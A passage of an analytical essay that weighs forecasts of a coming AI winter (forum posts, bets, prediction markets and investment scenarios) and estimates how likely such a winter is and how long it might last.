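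The more careful forecasts did better. In December 2019, *Another AI winter*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would clearly decline over about five years, a 40 per cent chance that it clearly would not, and a 50 per cent chance that the result would be ambiguous. Its author was also willing to bet that AI researchers would spend more on computing power in 2024 than in 2019, and they spent far more. Private investment fell for two years during the period but finished at more than twice its 2019 level, so the fairest verdict is that AI clearly did not decline. Putting half the probability on an ambiguous result made the forecast hard to prove wrong.

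The discussion under the post also shows how easily people can attribute a failed forecast to someone who didn't make it. The post originally said that the economist Robin Hanson had predicted a 20 per cent fall in staff at the AI company DeepMind. Hanson replied that he had only proposed the question for others to forecast.

### The 2023 essay and a bet on a crash

*The prospect of an AI winter*, a 2023 essay, gave the clearest definition of a winter and the lowest probability of one. It defined a winter as a fall of at least 50 per cent in annual global investment in AI, and put the chance of one by 2030 at 5 per cent. The essay was a reply to William Eden, who expected a winter because he thought AI was unreliable, chips were improving more slowly and AI products would not earn enough. It answered that people already wanted to use the products, and that earlier winters had happened mainly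 because AI failed to deliver useful results.

A 5 per cent chance over nearly seven years is less than 0.8 per cent a year, close to the bottom of the interval for two winters in 38 years. That count would have given roughly 30 per cent for the same period, so the author was relying almost entirely on the inside view, which has looked right about the technology so far. Eden's doubts about earnings are harder to dismiss, since AI companies' revenue and the cost of their data centres have both grown enormously.

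No fall of 50 per cent had occurred by December 2026, but the forecast still has several years to run. Quarterly AI funding fell by more than half during 2026, but the definition uses annual totals. If funding stayed at its third-quarter level, the 2027 total would be about 31 per cent below the 2026 total. Whether the forecast proves correct could also depend on the data used. The essay mentions a 49 per cent fall in corporate AI investment between 2014 and 2015, but Stanford's 2026 figures show a 34 per cent rise over the same period.

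*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defined a crash by the revenue of three prominent AI companies rather than by investment totals. Remmelt, who bet on a crash, put the chance of winning at about a quarter, while Marcus, who bet against one, put the chance of a crash at 4 per cent. One condition for a crash was that Nvidia's data centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. Nvidia's total revenue in its latest quarter was more than 13 times that amount, so the condition was far from being met. Its shares had just fallen sharply, however, so a bet on share prices might have ended differently.

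### What forecasters expected in 2025 and 2026

Prediction markets, where people trade on the answer to a question and the price gives a rough probability, show the same sensitivity to definitions. *AI bubble pops in 2026?*, on the play-money site Manifold, stood at 45 per cent in December 2025. A lasting fall of 20 per cent in seven large technology stocks within three months would be enough for a "yes". Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by* stood at 24 per cent in May 2026 for a burst by the end of the year, but it required three separate conditions within 90 days. One was a fall of 50 per cent in Nvidia's share price from its peak. Huxiu reports that Nvidia lost 46 per cent of its market value in seven weeks that autumn, so even that panic did not quite meet this condition.

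An even looser question on Manifold asked whether any of a list of AI researchers would say that AI was in a winter. In September 2024 its prices implied a 42 per cent chance of this before 2028 and a 65 per cent chance before 2030, according to *Which of the following AI pundits will publicly recant the belief*. These probabilities are almost no evidence about funding, because one pessimist on the list could make the answer yes.

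None of the markets covered a lasting fall in spending. The closest question, on the forecasting site Metaculus, was about total annual investment in AI companies. Forecasters expected $634 billion in 2025 and $1.91 trillion in 2032, both in 2021 dollars. These figures are displayed beside an older Metaculus question, Anthony (2018), *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*. The forecast implies long-term growth but doesn't rule out a bust, because investment could halve, recover and still triple over the seven years.

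Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard expects a bust. *AI崩盘终极推演*, by 董, reports his October 2026 scenario, in which the boom in AI capital expenditure ends in early 2028 and technology shares fall by 40 per cent. The United States has a mild recession, and lenders lose $125 billion to $190 billion. Hyperscalers survive, but smaller cloud companies and independent model developers default. Perkins argues that the industry needs annual revenue of $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion by 2030 to justify its spending. That is about 14 times the current level, so revenue would have to almost double every year for four years. This is a serious reason to expect disappointment, but Perkins gives a date without a probability, and forecasters find the timing of a bust the hardest part to get right.

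The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects rapid advances rather than a stall. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company would choose such an AI over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

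Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If it is right, a winter would have to begin within about a year to arrive before AI could be doing most of its own research. The two-winter count puts the chance of that at only about 5 per cent.

The group has recently both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress, which is a reason for caution about its forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as in their published scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. In November, however, they inferred a speed-up from AI that their most aggressive model, less than three months earlier, had given a chance of under 4 per cent. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's estimate of how much research at Anthropic had accelerated, though other researchers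 attribute part of that acceleration to more computing power.

A deliberate slowdown would be a new kind of AI winter. Another Manifold question, *Contingent on AI being perceived as a threat*, gave an 18 per cent chance in October 2025 that people would deliberately cause an AI winter before 2030. The question also required polls in three rich countries, including the United States, to show that most people saw AI as a threat to humanity. The historical count includes no deliberate slowdowns, so its 24 per cent leaves out this risk.

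### How long a winter lasts

The average length of the two winters is either 6 years or about 15, depending on how one measures the second. Narrower falls in funding offer more cases:

| Fall in funding or interest | End point | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First winter, from 1974 | Usual date, 1980 | 6 years |
| Second winter, from 1987 | Usual date, 1993 | 6 years |
| Second winter, from 1987 | Later date in some accounts, 2000 | 13 years |
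| Second winter, from 1987 | Investors return in large numbers, 2012 | 25 years |
| DARPA's basic AI budget, from 1989 | Large part restored, 1991 | 2 to 3 years |
| American telecommunications, from 2000 | Industry stabilises, 2004 | 4 years |
| Private AI investment, from 2021 | Passes its old peak, 2024 | 3 years |
| Driverless-car funding, from 2021 | Passes its old peak, 2026 | 5 years |

In most of the short episodes, the technology kept improving even as investors lost money. Funding for driverless cars and telecommunications recovered once companies had cut costs or demand had grown. After the expert-systems collapse, investors returned in large numbers only when a different method, deep learning, was ready. DARPA's budget is the exception among the short episodes, since it recovered after a change of personnel, without a breakthrough. On this evidence, an investment bust alone might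 last two to five years. A bust combined with a scaling plateau could last much longer, because recovery could depend on a new method, and it is hard to predict when one will be discovered.

The chance that AI will be in a winter at a given date also depends on how long winters last. Suppose a winter has a 5.3 per cent chance of starting each year. If winters last 25 years, the chance that AI will be in one five years from now is 24 per cent, because any winter that began in the meantime would still be going on. If they last three years, the chance drops to about 13 per cent, because a winter that began in the first two years would be over.

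### Reasons to expect a shorter or longer stall

*Another AI winter* argues that future cycles will be shorter because AI research has moved from universities to industry. A company learns within months whether customers want a product, while an academic field can follow a poor idea for years. This is plausible, but the expert-systems industry also had customers and still recovered slowly. A stronger reason to expect a shorter bust is that AI would probably keep improving during it, so investors would have a much more useful technology to return to. Even if the supply of computing power stopped growing, three years of better algorithms might lengthen time horizons by a factor of four to eleven, under the slowdown assumptions used earlier.

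Recent recoveries have also been quick once they started. According to Huxiu, funding for AI chip companies rose from $0.9 billion in 2023 to $15.4 billion in 2026, and funding for AI drug discovery rose from $0.1 billion in 2022 to $8.9 billion. But when driverless-car funding recovered, it was more concentrated. Waymo took 68 per cent of it from 2024 to 2026, whereas Cruise, the leader in the first wave, had taken 23 per cent. Total funding can therefore recover while many companies and their staff are still in a winter.

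The rising cost of training could make a stall longer. *What happens if we have another AI winter* estimates that the largest training run cost up to $5 million in 2020 and that costs rose about 300-fold over the next five years. Another such rise would bring the cost to $500 billion in 2030, more than technology companies could afford. Unless AI had transformed the economy by then, progress would taper off, perhaps for a long time. Many of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less computing power than this trend suggests, so the limit may arrive later. Still, investors who had just lost money would have to pay more than ever to resume scaling at the old pace.

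Debt could also delay a recovery, because companies and lenders would have to settle old losses before financing new data centres. Political limits might delay it even longer, because investors can change their minds within a quarter, while a ban on building data centres or training larger models stays in force until a government repeals it. If a bust led voters to demand such limits, how long the bust lasted would depend on politics as much as on the technology or the market.
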